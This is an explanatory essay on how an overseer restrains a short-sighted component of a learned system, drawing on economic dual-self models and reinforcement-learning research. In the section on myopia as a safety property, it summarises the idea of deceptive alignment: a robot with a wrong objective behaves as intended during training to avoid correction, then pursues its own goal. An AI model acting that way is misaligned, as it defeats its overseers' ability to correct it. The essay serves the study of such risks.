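# How an overseer restrains a short-sighted part of a learned system, and what the restraint costs

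## What is a short-sighted component, and why might a trained system have one?

A short-sighted, or myopic, component is a part of a learned system that gives little or no weight to rewards beyond a short time horizon. Without restraint, it would choose actions by its own rule or objective and often take a small gain now over a larger one later. An overseer is whatever restrains it, which could be another part of the same system, a second model, the training process or a person.

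Several fields study parts of this arrangement. Economists model a person with a self-control problem as a planner restraining an impulsive self. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, study how far ahead an agent should look and what it costs to supervise one. AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, have asked whether short-sightedness might sometimes make a system safer. No single literature combines this work, and the economists' models describe people, so applying them to machines requires separate evidence.

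### Policies, rewards and the weight of the future

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is the weight between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay, so that a course of action is worth

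r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward that comes at once, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away keeps about 73% of its value. With γ = 0.2 it keeps less than 1%. The optimization horizon sets a similar limit inside training: it is the number of steps whose rewards training credits to an action. The two meet at the extreme. A horizon of one step, where an action earns credit only for the reward it brings immediately, is the same as γ = 0, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, point out.

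Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 now and action B gives a reward of 3 one step later. With a discount factor of γ, A is worth 1 and B is worth 3γ, so B is the better choice whenever γ exceeds 1/3. A short-sighted component with γ1 = 0.2 values B at 0.6 and takes A, while an overseer with γ2 = 0.9 values B at 2.7 and ranks it above A.

The component and the overseer can both be right about the size and timing of each action's reward and still disagree about what to do. By its own weighting, the component loses 0.4 if the overseer makes it take B, while the overseer loses 1.7 by its weighting if the component takes A. Far-sightedness is a matter of degree. Even this overseer would prefer A if B's reward took eleven steps to arrive, since 3 × 0.9¹¹ is about 0.94.

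### Three things called myopia

Researchers use "myopia" to describe objectives, training rules and patterns of behaviour. A system can be myopic in any one of these senses without being myopic in the others.

The component in the example has a myopic objective, meaning that it would give the future little weight even with perfect information and unlimited computing power. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay from the online alignment community, considers an agent that gives later rewards no weight at all, and includes a small test for it. Pressing a button adds 1 to the reward in the current episode (one complete run of a task) and subtracts 10 in the next. An agent that ignores the next episode presses the button, but one that weighs it at more than a tenth does not. Whether a component acts short-sightedly therefore depends on the size of the rewards as well as on its discount factor.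 If one episode counts as one step of delay, even the component with γ1 = 0.2 would leave the button alone.

A training rule is myopic when it credits an action only with near-term rewards, but a system trained this way will not necessarily act myopically. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of language models, which learn by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time yet write coherent paragraphs. *Open Problems with Myopia* likewise distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, which the training might produce but does not guarantee.

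Conversely, training that rewards a delayed result can produce a short-sighted system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a training environment where the reward depends on a lamp, and the only way to turn on the lamp is to press a button ten seconds earlier. A system that aims at light and a system that aims at button presses will both press as often as they can, so training that selects on behaviour does not favour either. The system that aims at presses is short-sighted because it achieves its aim as soon as it presses, even though the reward comes ten seconds later.

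Finally, behaviour can look short-sighted because a system lacks knowledge or skill. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 language models a standard problem called a multi-armed bandit, in which a player has 50 tries at a row of buttons with unknown average payouts and is told to maximize the total. A good player tries unfamiliar buttons early to find out which pays best, even though this may lower the immediate payout. The two larger models instead settled early on the best button they had seen so far. They tried only about 65% of the buttons when there were ten, even when they could reason in writing first, and about 45% when there were twenty.

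The models' written reasoning suggests that a low discount factor does not explain those choices, though someone who saw only the choices might infer one. The models' rationales were correct in 87% of cases, but in 64% of those cases the model still took the greedy action, the one that looked best so far. Schmied and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap. They narrowed it with further reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning, though the models still explored less well than they should have. The models were small and medium-sized, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the largest current systems.

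Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to analyze such failures in more detail. Their agent, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activations, and its values from its choices. They then computed two losses. The first was how far an action fell short of the best action given the model's own belief, and the second was how much more the model could have gained by knowing its true state. Over 3,194 decisions, the first loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after the model reasoned, while the second rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Reasoning brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs but did not improve the beliefs. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its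 way and then walked into it.

The split is rough. The estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's held-out actions before reasoning and 45% after, where guessing among four directions would get 25%. Okcu and colleagues do not claim that the numbers identify the cause of any single failure. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark for long-running decision tasks, studies the same problem from outside the model. It compares the agent with a reference policy that has the same information, so a shortfall cannot come from facts the agent never had. It also measures how late the agent detects a problem separately from whether the agent acts on it.

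We should be just as cautious about apparent patience. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that the language models they tested discounted delayed money three to eight times less steeply than people do. They then offered a four-billion-parameter Qwen model either $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The model chose the larger sum 47 to 53% of the time, and the order of the options affected its answers far more than the amounts did. These choices don't seem far-sighted. Of 29 other models, only frontier ones scored 95 to 100% on the same test, and some of those used a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

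The remedy therefore depends on the kind of myopia. An agent that takes A because it does not know about the 3 will switch to B when someone tells it, but telling the component with γ1 = 0.2 will not change its choice, because it already knows about the 3 when it takes A.

### Why training might leave a short-sighted part behind

In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, offers one possible explanation, starting with people. He writes that he feels as though he is the planning module of his mind, making long-term plans and fighting lower-level instincts. Which side wins depends partly on fixed rules and partly on which side has been better at getting reinforced in the past.

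Alexander then applies this picture to machines. Gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score, would first find reflexes: quick hacks that do reasonably well on the task. Later, some of these might combine or evolve into a planner, "superimposed" on the reflexes. A new planner does worse than the reflexes at most things, so the system needs a policy for which of the two controls its actions, and early in training that policy will give control mostly to the reflexes. As the planner improves, it should take control in more situations. But training may end before it has control everywhere it should, and the finished system would still act on its reflexes in some situations, which Alexander likens to human weakness of will. He thinks we may get AIs like this before we get the single-minded ones that many stories of AI risk describe. He also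 admits he does not know how true the underlying story about people is.

A reflex need not be short-sighted, and Alexander does not explain why it would be. A reflex has no discount factor, and it can serve a distant goal, as when a chess program's habit of protecting its queen helps it win the game. To behave like the component with γ1 = 0.2, reflexes would have to favor near rewards. Perhaps they would, since an immediate reward is easier to connect with the action that caused it, but this is an extra assumption.

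Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer. If it produces a network that itself searches through options and picks those that score well on some internal objective, they call that network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" from the Greek for below, as the opposite of "meta"). Programmers write the base objective used in training, but the network's internal objective, called the mesa-objective, is whatever training happened to find.

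One reason to expect that objective to be a proxy is that proxies save computation. Training can build in a preference for things that tend to lead to reward, so the system need not work out the whole causal chain each time it acts. The paper's example is evolution. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child who stubbed a toe would have to work out that the injury slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Responding to pain takes much less computation. Pain also comes much sooner than the effect on reproduction, which makes the argument relevant to short-sightedness, although a proxy need not come sooner than the thing it stands for.

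A trained system might also have a short-sighted component because of the order in which it learns. Gradient descent improves each parameter given the current state of the others, so it tends to develop processes that are useful by themselves before processes that depend on others. A system can benefit from learning how its actions affect a proxy before it has learned how the proxy affects the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that such systems might become competent at pursuing proxies first and come to share the base objective later, if at all.

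They also ask when training would produce a searching system at all, since well-tuned rules are enough for a game like tic-tac-toe. Their toy model says that training settles on the amount of search x that maximizes

(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total optimization effort that training can spend, measured in bits, f(x) is the effort it takes to produce a system capable of x bits of search, and N is the number of different situations the system will face. Training has to divide the effort it spends on tuning rules among all N situations, while search adapts to whichever one comes up. Suppose adding 10 bits of search takes 100 bits of training effort. With 5 situations, each gains 10 bits of search but loses 20 bits of tuning, a net loss of 10 bits. With 50 situations, each loses only 2 bits of tuning, so adding search gives a net gain of 8 bits. Hubinger and colleagues warn that their model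 rests on questionable simplifications.

This account agrees with Alexander's on the order of events, with simple mechanisms that take little computation coming first and more capable planning later. But Alexander's account also needs the old reflexes to survive alongside the new planner and compete with it for control, which this one does not support. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to describe the whole network, running a search with an objective of its own, and they specifically warn against reading the term as a subagent inside the network. Both accounts are hypotheses about how training unfolds, and neither comes with experimental observations of the process. Only research on the internals of actual networks can show whether they contain distinct components.

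### A fault to correct or a property to preserve

In the choice between A and B, short-sightedness makes the component give up a reward of 3 for a reward of 1. This is a fault if the overseer's discount factor reflects what the designers want. But a short horizon can also limit the damage when a system has the wrong goal.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a robot on a small grid. The designers want it to reach the left corner, but it has acquired the objective of reaching the right one. It will run five times, and training can correct it only after the first two runs. If it goes right during those two, training replaces its objective with the intended one. A robot that counts successes over all five runs, and knows the rules, does best by going left twice and then right three times. If its objective covers only the current run, it goes right immediately and training corrects it.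 Hubinger and colleagues call the strategy of going left first deceptive alignment, and the first condition they list for it is an objective that extends across parameter updates. This is partly why some researchers want to keep certain systems short-sighted, and why Farquhar and colleagues deliberately train systems to be so.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes several ways the protection can fail. Suppose pressing the button still gives a reward of 1 now, but the penalty of 10 falls on every agent after step 1,000, and the agent is unsure which step it is at. If it puts more than a 10% chance on being past step 1,000, it won't press the button, even though it gives no weight to future rewards. An agent might also have the immediate goal of not pressing the button. According to the essay, this second case seems unlikely to matter much in practice, but it shows that any sequence of actions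 is consistent with some short-sighted goal, so knowing that a system is myopic can't by itself guarantee that it is safe.

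## How do economists model a planner that restrains an impulsive self?

Economists became interested in self-control partly because of a puzzle about saving. In standard consumer theory, giving up options cannot make people better off, because they can always ignore an option they don't want. Yet people often give up options. For many years, savers put money aside for the holiday in Christmas clubs, accounts that paid no interest, even though an ordinary savings account seemed better in every way.

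In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Thaler and Shefrin (1981) proposed that a person acts as both a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer. Shefrin (2025) calls this the first formal economic model to divide an individual's decisions between two systems. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) included it among Thaler's contributions when it awarded him the Nobel prize in economics.

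The economist Robert Strotz argued in 1955 that people whose discount rates rise as a reward gets close will make plans and then abandon them, so it can be rational to bind oneself in advance. In an early version of their paper, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) objected that a change of taste alone does not justify this. Suppose a man shopping at 3 p.m. prefers fish for dinner but knows he will prefer meat when he sits down to eat. He should buy fish only if his earlier preference deserves more weight than his later one. The earlier preference clearly does deserve more weight for a man who knows he always orders too much when he is hungry. The planner is the part of the person that makes this judgment.

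### The planner and the doers

In Shefrin and Thaler's model, a person who lives for T periods has one planner and T doers. Each doer chooses how much to consume in one period and cares only about that period. The planner cares about the satisfaction of all the doers but has no direct control over spending. Without restraint, the first doer would borrow against all of the person's future income and spend it, leaving nothing for the others.

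The planner can restrain a doer in two ways. It can impose a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, that limits the doer's choices. Or it can let the doer choose freely but change what the doer wants, by raising a number θ that Shefrin and Thaler suggest thinking of as guilt. A guiltier doer stops spending sooner, but it also enjoys whatever it spends less. The planner therefore raises θ only until the extra loss to the current doer equals the extra gain to later ones. If a rule leaves the doer no choice, θ can stay at zero and the doer fully enjoys what the rule allows.

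Rules have their own drawbacks, which Shefrin and Thaler illustrate with a bank owner who hires a loan officer. The owner can require the officer to follow a credit-scoring formula or let the officer interview applicants and use judgment. Interviews may reveal things the formula misses. But an officer as skilled as the owner may still be careless or dishonest, because the officer doesn't keep the profits. The owner might therefore allow judgment only when an applicant's score is near the cutoff, or forbid the officer to decide on loans to friends and relatives. People use similar partial rules on themselves when they avoid credit cards or keep the refrigerator empty.

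Shefrin and Thaler had limited evidence for their model. They predicted that people who have to save through a pension will reduce their other saving by less than the amount they save through the pension. A 1965 study by Philip Cagan found that pension members saved more in other ways, though this may be because people who like to save choose jobs with pensions. Alicia Munnell reanalysed his data with a different measure of saving and found no significant effect, but her later study of men over 45 found that pensions reduced other saving. Shefrin and Thaler thought the results supported their model but admitted that standard theory made no clear prediction to compare with theirs.

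### The dual-self game

*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) turned the same idea into a general model that defines the cost of restraint more precisely. The model has one patient long-run self and a new short-run self in each period. All the selves get the same utility from what happens in a given period and differ only in how they weigh the future. The short-run self gives it no weight (γ1 = 0), while the long-run self discounts it by a factor of γ2 per period.

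Each period proceeds as follows:

1. The long-run self sees the current state y, such as the person's wealth, and chooses a self-control action r. Choosing r = 0 means using no self-control.
2. The choice of r changes the short-run self's preferences, so that action a now gives it utility u(y, r, a).
3. The short-run self sees r and takes the action that it now likes best.
4. The state and the action determine what the next state is likely to be, and a new short-run self takes over.

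The long-run self can influence the world only through the short-run self's preferences. It cannot commit to a plan for the whole game, so it must decide each period how much control to use. When control through r reduces the short-run self's utility, the long-run self bears the loss too, because it shares that utility. Fudenberg and Levine do not say what r is physically, since their predictions concern only people's actions.

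To get the short-run self to take action a, the long-run self chooses the r that makes a the short-run self's favorite action with the smallest loss of utility. The control cost C(y, a) is the utility of a without control minus its utility under that r. It is zero if the short-run self would have chosen a anyway.

### How the game becomes one optimization

Games between several decision-makers can be hard to solve, but Fudenberg and Levine prove that this one has the same solutions as a problem with a single decision-maker, who chooses actions to maximize the discounted sum of

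u(y, 0, a) − C(y, a)

The proof relies on four assumptions, along with a technical condition that keeps the total from growing without limit:

- Using any self-control lowers utility.
- For every action, there is some r that would make the short-run self choose it.
- Utility changes continuously with r and a.
- When the short-run self is indifferent between actions, the long-run self can tip the balance at negligible cost.

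Each short-run self acts once and doesn't care what happens afterwards, so it has no reason to bargain, bluff or predict what the long-run self will do next, and just responds to r. Under the second assumption, the long-run self can get any action it wants by incurring C, so it only has to decide which actions are worth C.

In the economic applications that Fudenberg and Levine consider, the dual-self model typically has only one equilibrium. This is a practical advantage over quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the model that economists more often used for such problems. That model has a different self in each period, and each one puts extra weight on its own present. Because every self has to anticipate what its successors will do, the game often has several equilibria, some of which involve odd cycles.

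To calculate anything, we also need a formula for C. The simplest assumption is that the cost is proportional to the utility that the short-run self gives up:

C = ψ × (utility of the most tempting action − utility of the action taken)

Both utilities are measured without self-control, and ψ is the control-cost weight. Fudenberg and Levine use this linear formula in most of their applications, though they think a cost that rises more than proportionally fits some experiments better.

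In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now (A) and 3 one step later (B), a short-run self with γ1 = 0 gives up 1 by taking B, so by the formula restraint costs ψ. The overseer gains 1.7 from B by its own weighting, so it should enforce B if ψ is less than 1.7 and otherwise allow A. A system that takes A may therefore have a far-sighted overseer that correctly chose not to intervene.

### Saving with a control cost

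Fudenberg and Levine's main example is a person who starts with wealth w and has no other income. Each period the person saves a share s and spends the rest. Savings grow by a factor R, so wealth in the next period is Rsw. The utility of spending is its logarithm, so each extra dollar spent adds less utility than the one before.

The short-run self would like to spend everything, which would give it log w. If it spends only (1 − s)w, the control cost is ψ[log w − log((1 − s)w)]. Subtracting this from the utility of spending gives the long-run self's payoff for the period:

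(1 + ψ) log(consumption) − ψ log(wealth)

Since consumption is (1 − s)w, this equals (1 + ψ) log(1 − s) + log w. The control cost makes the share spent today count 1 + ψ times as much, while the weight on log wealth stays at 1. Greater wealth allows more spending later but also tempts later short-run selves more. The two effects of ψ cancel out in this formula, so the long-run self has an extra reason to allow spending today without an extra reason to save for tomorrow.

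Fudenberg and Levine show that the best plan saves the same share in every period. Wealth after t periods is then (Rs)ᵗw, and the discounted total comes to

[(1 + ψ) log(1 − s) + log w] / (1 − γ2) + γ2 log(Rs) / (1 − γ2)²

Saving more lowers the first term and raises the second. At the best savings rate, a small change in s affects both equally:

(1 + ψ) / (1 − s) = γ2 / [(1 − γ2)s]

Solving for s gives

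s = γ2 / (1 + ψ(1 − γ2))

With γ2 = 0.9 and no control cost, the person saves 90% of their wealth. A control cost of ψ = 1 lowers the savings rate to 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, so someone with $100 spends about $18 in the first period instead of $10. With ψ = 5, the rate falls to 60%. The return R does not affect the savings rate.

The formula matches the paper's main results that people save less when self-control is more costly and more when the long-run self is more patient. Fudenberg and Levine also say that greater patience tends to widen the gap between the savings rates with and without control costs. In the formula, the gap widens only up to a point and then narrows. With ψ = 1, it is about 17 percentage points at γ2 = 0.5, 8 at 0.9 and 1 at 0.99.

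### Why a bank account helps

The person in this example can reach all their wealth whenever they are tempted. Fudenberg and Levine next split each period into a visit to the bank and a visit to a nightclub. At the bank, the person cannot consume anything and decides only how much cash to withdraw. At the nightclub, they can spend only that cash.

The size of the withdrawal doesn't affect anything the short-run self at the bank wants now, so the long-run self can limit the withdrawal to $10 out of $100 with no control cost. At the nightclub, the next short-run self spends all $10. That is its most tempting option, so there is no control cost there either, and the savings rate returns to 90%.

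With γ2 = 0.9 and ψ = 1, the bank raises the long-run self's total utility by about 19.6 units. About 17.0 of these are control cost that the person no longer incurs, and only 2.6 come from saving 90% instead of 82%. Looking only at savings would therefore miss most of the cost of self-control in this model.

The same reasoning explains why people can seem patient about distant choices and impatient about immediate ones. Suppose ψ = 2, so the long-run self lets the short-run self take A. If a binding choice between A and B is instead made one step before A is available, neither option gives any reward at the time of choosing, so the short-run self is indifferent and the control cost is zero. The long-run self then picks B, although its discount factor has not changed.

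Commitment works less well when something unexpected happens. In the model, a person who unexpectedly receives money at the nightclub spends all of it if it is no more than ψ times the cash they brought. With $300 in cash and ψ = 0.05, for example, they would spend any windfall up to $15. Restraint is worthwhile only for a larger windfall. If the person expects a cash machine at the nightclub, they can compensate by bringing less cash, but only if the machine offers no more than they planned to spend.

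The argument also depends on the short-run self caring only about the present. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) criticized their earlier model because even a very short delay between decisions could change its predictions. They showed that the problem disappears if the short-run self gives some weight to the near future.

This makes the control cost of commitment small but not zero. For the component with γ1 = 0.2, suppose the control cost is ψ times the component's loss by its own weighting. When A is available immediately, the component loses 0.4 by taking B. When A is one step away, the component values A at 0.2 and B at 0.12, so it loses only 0.08 by committing to B. With ψ = 5, the control cost of restraint at the last moment would be 2, which is more than the overseer's gain of 1.7. One step earlier, the control cost would be 0.4 and the gain 1.53. The earlier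 the overseer acts, the smaller the control cost is relative to the gain.

### What carries over to a learned system

The mathematics of both models can also describe a machine, but only if the machine's parts meet the same assumptions.

| Part of the model | Possible counterpart in a learned system | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| State y and action a | What the system observes and what it does | Direct; reinforcement learning uses the same terms |
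| Long-run self | An overseer that gives weight to later rewards | Direct if the designer sets γ2; otherwise someone has to infer it from behavior |
| Short-run self | A component that favors near rewards | Uncertain, since short-sighted training does not guarantee a short-sighted component |
| Self-control action r | An instruction, a penalty or a change to internal activations that alters what the component prefers | Partial, because it may work for some actions and fail for others |
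| Control-cost weight ψ | A penalty in the overseer's objective | Direct if the designer includes one; otherwise only an analogy |
| Money left in the bank | Budgets or permissions that someone limits before the component acts | Close, if the component cannot get around the limit |

The control cost is the weakest part of the comparison. In the economists' models, restraint is unpleasant, and the long-run self shares the unpleasantness. Overruling a trained component has no such built-in effect, so any control cost depends on the designer or the architecture. If a program blocks A and carries out B itself, the component may assign B a low value, but the overseer loses nothing unless someone has written that loss into its objective. If no one has, ψ is zero and the savings rate in the example would be 90% even without a bank. Restraint could still require extra computing or lead to worse answers,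 but there is no reason to expect these effects to be proportional to the reward that the component gives up.

A program that carries out B itself also differs from the long-run self, which has to make the short-run self want B. The dual-self model therefore better describes an overseer that works by persuasion, such as one that adds instructions to a language model's prompt. For such an overseer, the assumption that every action has some r that produces it may well be false. If no instruction makes the component choose B, the cost of B is infinite, however much the overseer values it.

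The two selves also agree on how good each period is, so Fudenberg and Levine can use the long-run self's utility to measure the person's welfare. A component that has learned a proxy might value even immediate rewards differently from its overseer. The overseer would then have to correct the component's goal as well as its impatience, and the reward the component gives up might have no value to anyone else.

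An overseer may also know less than the long-run self does. Embrey (2019), in *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling*, notes that most dual-self models assume the deliberative self fully understands what the other self is trying to maximize, which economists in the field have called unrealistic. The assumption is no safer for a neural network, because researchers have to infer its objectives. Embrey prefers models in which the deliberative self overrides the impulsive one only with some probability, which varies with the person and the situation. These models are closer to Scott Alexander's picture of a planner that has control only in some situations.

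The dual-self model mostly leaves out training, which can change a component permanently. In the model, r affects only the current short-run self, and using self-control today does not make it easier tomorrow. Fudenberg and Levine suggest, as a subject for later work, that the long-run self might teach the short-run self good habits by rewarding it for things that bring later benefits. They based this speculation about people on introspection and casual observation. A designer who trains a component on delayed rewards is directly attempting this kind of teaching.

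Because the game reduces to one optimization, a single decision-maker that subtracts C from its utility would take the same actions as a long-run self restraining a series of short-run selves. Fudenberg and Levine accept this, saying that their model can equally well describe one self with two interacting subsystems. Even a perfect fit between the model and a system's behavior would therefore not show whether the system has a separate overseer.

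## How does restraint work over a long sequence of decisions?

In Fudenberg and Levine's first dual-self model, each short-run self acts once and gives later periods no weight. A component with γ1 = 0.2 gives them some weight, so the value it assigns to an action depends on who will control later actions. If the overseer is going to block A at the next step, keeping A available is worth less to the component.

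*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) extends the dual-system model to components that look ahead. Peysakhovich calls the component system 1 and the overseer system 2, after psychologists' names for fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The model describes human decisions, and Peysakhovich tried it only in simulation.

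### States, policies and control costs

The model uses a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task with many steps. Besides states, actions and rewards, it has a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action.

Peysakhovich gives the component and the overseer separate reward functions, r1 and r2, as well as separate discount factors. Unlike Fudenberg and Levine's two selves, they can therefore disagree about what is good. Two quantities describe how each of them evaluates a policy π (with i = 1 for the component and i = 2 for the overseer):

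- Vi(s, π) is the expected discounted reward from starting in state s and following π.
- Qi(s, a, π) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards.

If left alone, the component would follow the policy π1*. The control cost is again ψ times the value the component loses by departing from that policy.

Peysakhovich's example is a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut is worth 1 to the component and −1 to the overseer, while the smoothie is worth 0 to the component and 1 to the overseer. Choosing the smoothie gains the overseer 2 and loses the component 1, so the overseer enforces that choice if ψ is at most 2. If the dieter chooses today what to eat tomorrow, the gain shrinks to 2γ2 and the loss to γ1. The overseer then enforces the smoothie if ψ is at most 2γ2/γ1, a higher limit because γ2 is larger than γ1.

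### Naive and sophisticated components

In a longer sequence, how much the component loses at one step depends on what it expects at the next. Peysakhovich considers two possibilities.

A naive component evaluates each action as if it will get its way from the next step on. The control cost of action a is then

ψ[Q1(s, π1*(s), π1*) − Q1(s, a, π1*)]

The overseer subtracts this cost from its reward at every step and maximizes the total, discounted by γ2:

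V_naive(s, π) = r2(s, a) − ψ[Q1(s, π1*(s), π1*) − Q1(s, a, π1*)] + γ2 V_naive(s′, π)

where a is the action that π chooses in s and s′ is the next state. (The formula in the paper has s in place of s′ at the end, evidently a misprint.) The cost depends only on the current state and action, so this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with an altered reward. Standard methods solve it in two passes, first finding the component's preferred policy and then the overseer's best response.

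A sophisticated component takes the overseer's later interventions into account, so it evaluates the policy that the whole system will actually follow. The overseer maximizes

V_soph(s, π) = V2(s, π) − ψ[V1(s, π1*) − V1(s, π)]

Suppose ψ = 3 in the running example, where A yields 1 immediately and B yields 3 a step later. The overseer then enforces B when A is available. The system can either commit to B one step earlier or leave the choice open. Committing costs 3 × 0.08 = 0.24, whichever kind of component the system has.

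If the component is naive, leaving the choice open causes no loss at first, because the component's estimate assumes that it will get A. But enforcing B at the next step causes a loss of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, or 1.08 after discounting by γ2. Committing causes a loss of only 0.24, so the overseer would accept a further loss of up to 0.84 to be able to commit. If the component is sophisticated, its estimate already assumes that B will follow. Leaving the choice open then causes the same 0.24 loss as committing, so the overseer gains nothing by committing.

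Peysakhovich found a similar difference in a simulated grid containing a donut and a smoothie, with γ1 = 0.6, γ2 = 0.99 and ψ = 5. Reaching either item ended the run. Starting from a corner, the overseer alone would take the shortest path to the smoothie, and the component alone would go to the donut. Together they went to the smoothie by a longer path. This path passed one step from the donut when the component was sophisticated, but stayed much farther away when it was naive, because the overseer incurs a new control cost at each step that turns away from a donut the component still predicts it will reach.

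Even the sophisticated system ate the donut when it started close to it, as we would expect with ψ well above 2. The detour works as a commitment, although neither the component nor the overseer would choose that path on its own.

Peysakhovich thinks the naive assumption is more plausible for people but leaves the question to experiments. A learned component could be of either kind. If developers train a component alone and later add an overseer, the component's value estimates would probably ignore the overseer, at least at first. If the component learns from what happens while the overseer intervenes, its estimates could come to account for the interventions. The simulations don't settle this, because both systems in them have fixed rewards and compute their plans exactly.

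### Why the component's influence fades with distance

The sophisticated objective has a simpler form. The term V1(s, π1*) is the value that the component could get if it were in full control from state s. It is the same whatever policy the overseer chooses, so leaving it out doesn't change which policy is best from that state. The overseer therefore maximizes

V2(s, π) + ψV1(s, π)

This is a weighted sum of what the two want. A reward that arrives t steps from now contributes γ2ᵗr2 + ψγ1ᵗr1 to the sum. Dividing by γ2ᵗ gives

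r2 + ψ(γ1/γ2)ᵗr1

so the component's weight relative to the overseer's is ψ(γ1/γ2)ᵗ. In the running example, γ1/γ2 is about 0.22. With ψ = 5, the component has 5 times the overseer's weight over an immediate reward, about 1.1 times its weight over a reward one step away, and only about a twentieth of its weight three steps away. The component largely decides what happens now, and the overseer largely decides what the system plans for later.

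The system chooses B when ψ is no higher than the overseer's gain from B divided by the component's loss. If the system decides at the moment of choice, this limit is 1.7/0.4 = 4.25. If it makes a binding choice one step ahead, the limit is 1.53/0.08 = 19.125. Each further step ahead multiplies the limit by γ2/γ1 = 4.5.

For any ψ between 4.25 and 19.125, the system would commit to B in advance but takes A when the moment comes.

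A single agent that discounts exponentially, by the same factor at every step, would never reverse itself like this. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite a proof that only exponential discounting always keeps an agent's ranking of two reward sequences the same as time passes. When the component and overseer agree on rewards, their weighted sum discounts by a mixture of two exponentials. With ψ = 5, the first step of delay removes about 68% of a reward's weight, the second removes 47% of what remains, and the third removes 24% of what remains after that. The loss per step eventually approaches the overseer's 10%.

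### Does the algorithm find the best policy?

Peysakhovich adapts value iteration, a standard way of computing a policy, to the sophisticated case. Ordinary value iteration stores one estimated value for each state, but this version has to store two because V1 and V2 shrink at different rates:

1. Start with any guesses for V1 and V2 in every state.
2. For each action a in each state s, compute Q1 = r1 + γ1V1(s′) and Q2 = r2 + γ2V2(s′), averaging over the possible next states s′.
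3. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q2 + ψQ1.
4. Replace V1 and V2 in that state with the chosen action's Q1 and Q2.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values stop changing.

The paper claims that each round improves the policy, as measured by V2 + ψV1, and that the algorithm therefore converges to the optimal policy in any finite problem. Both claims can be false when the two discount factors differ.

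An optimal policy may not exist. Suppose ψ = 5 and the system has to wait one step before choosing between A and B, with no way to commit in advance. At the moment of choice, A is better because it scores 1 + 5 × 1 = 6, while B scores 2.7 + 5 × 0.6 = 5.7. One step earlier, B is better because a policy that ends in B scores 3.03, while one that ends in A scores 1.9. No policy is therefore best from both states. The algorithm returns A, which is the worse plan when scored from the start.

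The loss can be much larger when the choice repeats. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) considers an agent that either works or plays at each step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. If a plan's value is the sum of its discounted play and work rewards, always playing is worth 1.00, always working 3.00, and playing once before working forever 3.20. The agent therefore plays now and plans to work from the next step on. At the next step it faces the same choice and puts work off again, so it ends up always playing, which is worth 1.00.

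If we treat play as the component's reward and work as the overseer's, with ψ = 1, Peysakhovich's algorithm gives the same result. Today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options, so in each round the algorithm compares 0.5 for play with 0.3 for work and picks play. It converges, but to a policy worth a third as much as always working.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. If objectives can have different discount factors, no way of combining them satisfies a short list of requirements, including that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions match the preferences it will have tomorrow. Pitis avoids the problem by letting rewards depend on history, so that the agent can remember that it has already had its day of play. This takes one extra parameter for each objective.

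### What the algorithm finds instead

Strotz also suggested a different standard for agents whose preferences change over time. We can treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player can do better by changing its own action while all later players follow the policy. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, contrast this with a precommitted plan, which is best as judged at the first step but may be one the agent later wants to abandon. They argue for the equilibrium when commitment is unavailable or when the agent needs to keep reconsidering its plan as the environment changes.

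For tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, they find an equilibrium by working backwards. They work out the last player's choice first, then the choice of the player before it, given that choice, and so on. Peysakhovich's algorithm makes the same calculation if it starts with values of zero and we use the action from round n when n steps remain. If the task has no fixed end and the values converge, step 3 ensures that no single change of action would raise V2 + ψV1. The result is again an equilibrium, so we should expect the choice of A in the waiting example and the choice to always play in Pitis's example.

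Lesmana and Pun also explain why the usual argument for convergence can fail when preferences change over time. Ordinary methods assume that if a policy is better from the next step on, it remains better when we add the current step in front of it, which may not hold under changing preferences. They say it is unknown whether the policies learned by μAgent, an earlier model that combines several learners, are optimal. Peysakhovich had offered V2 + ψV1 as a foundation for that model.

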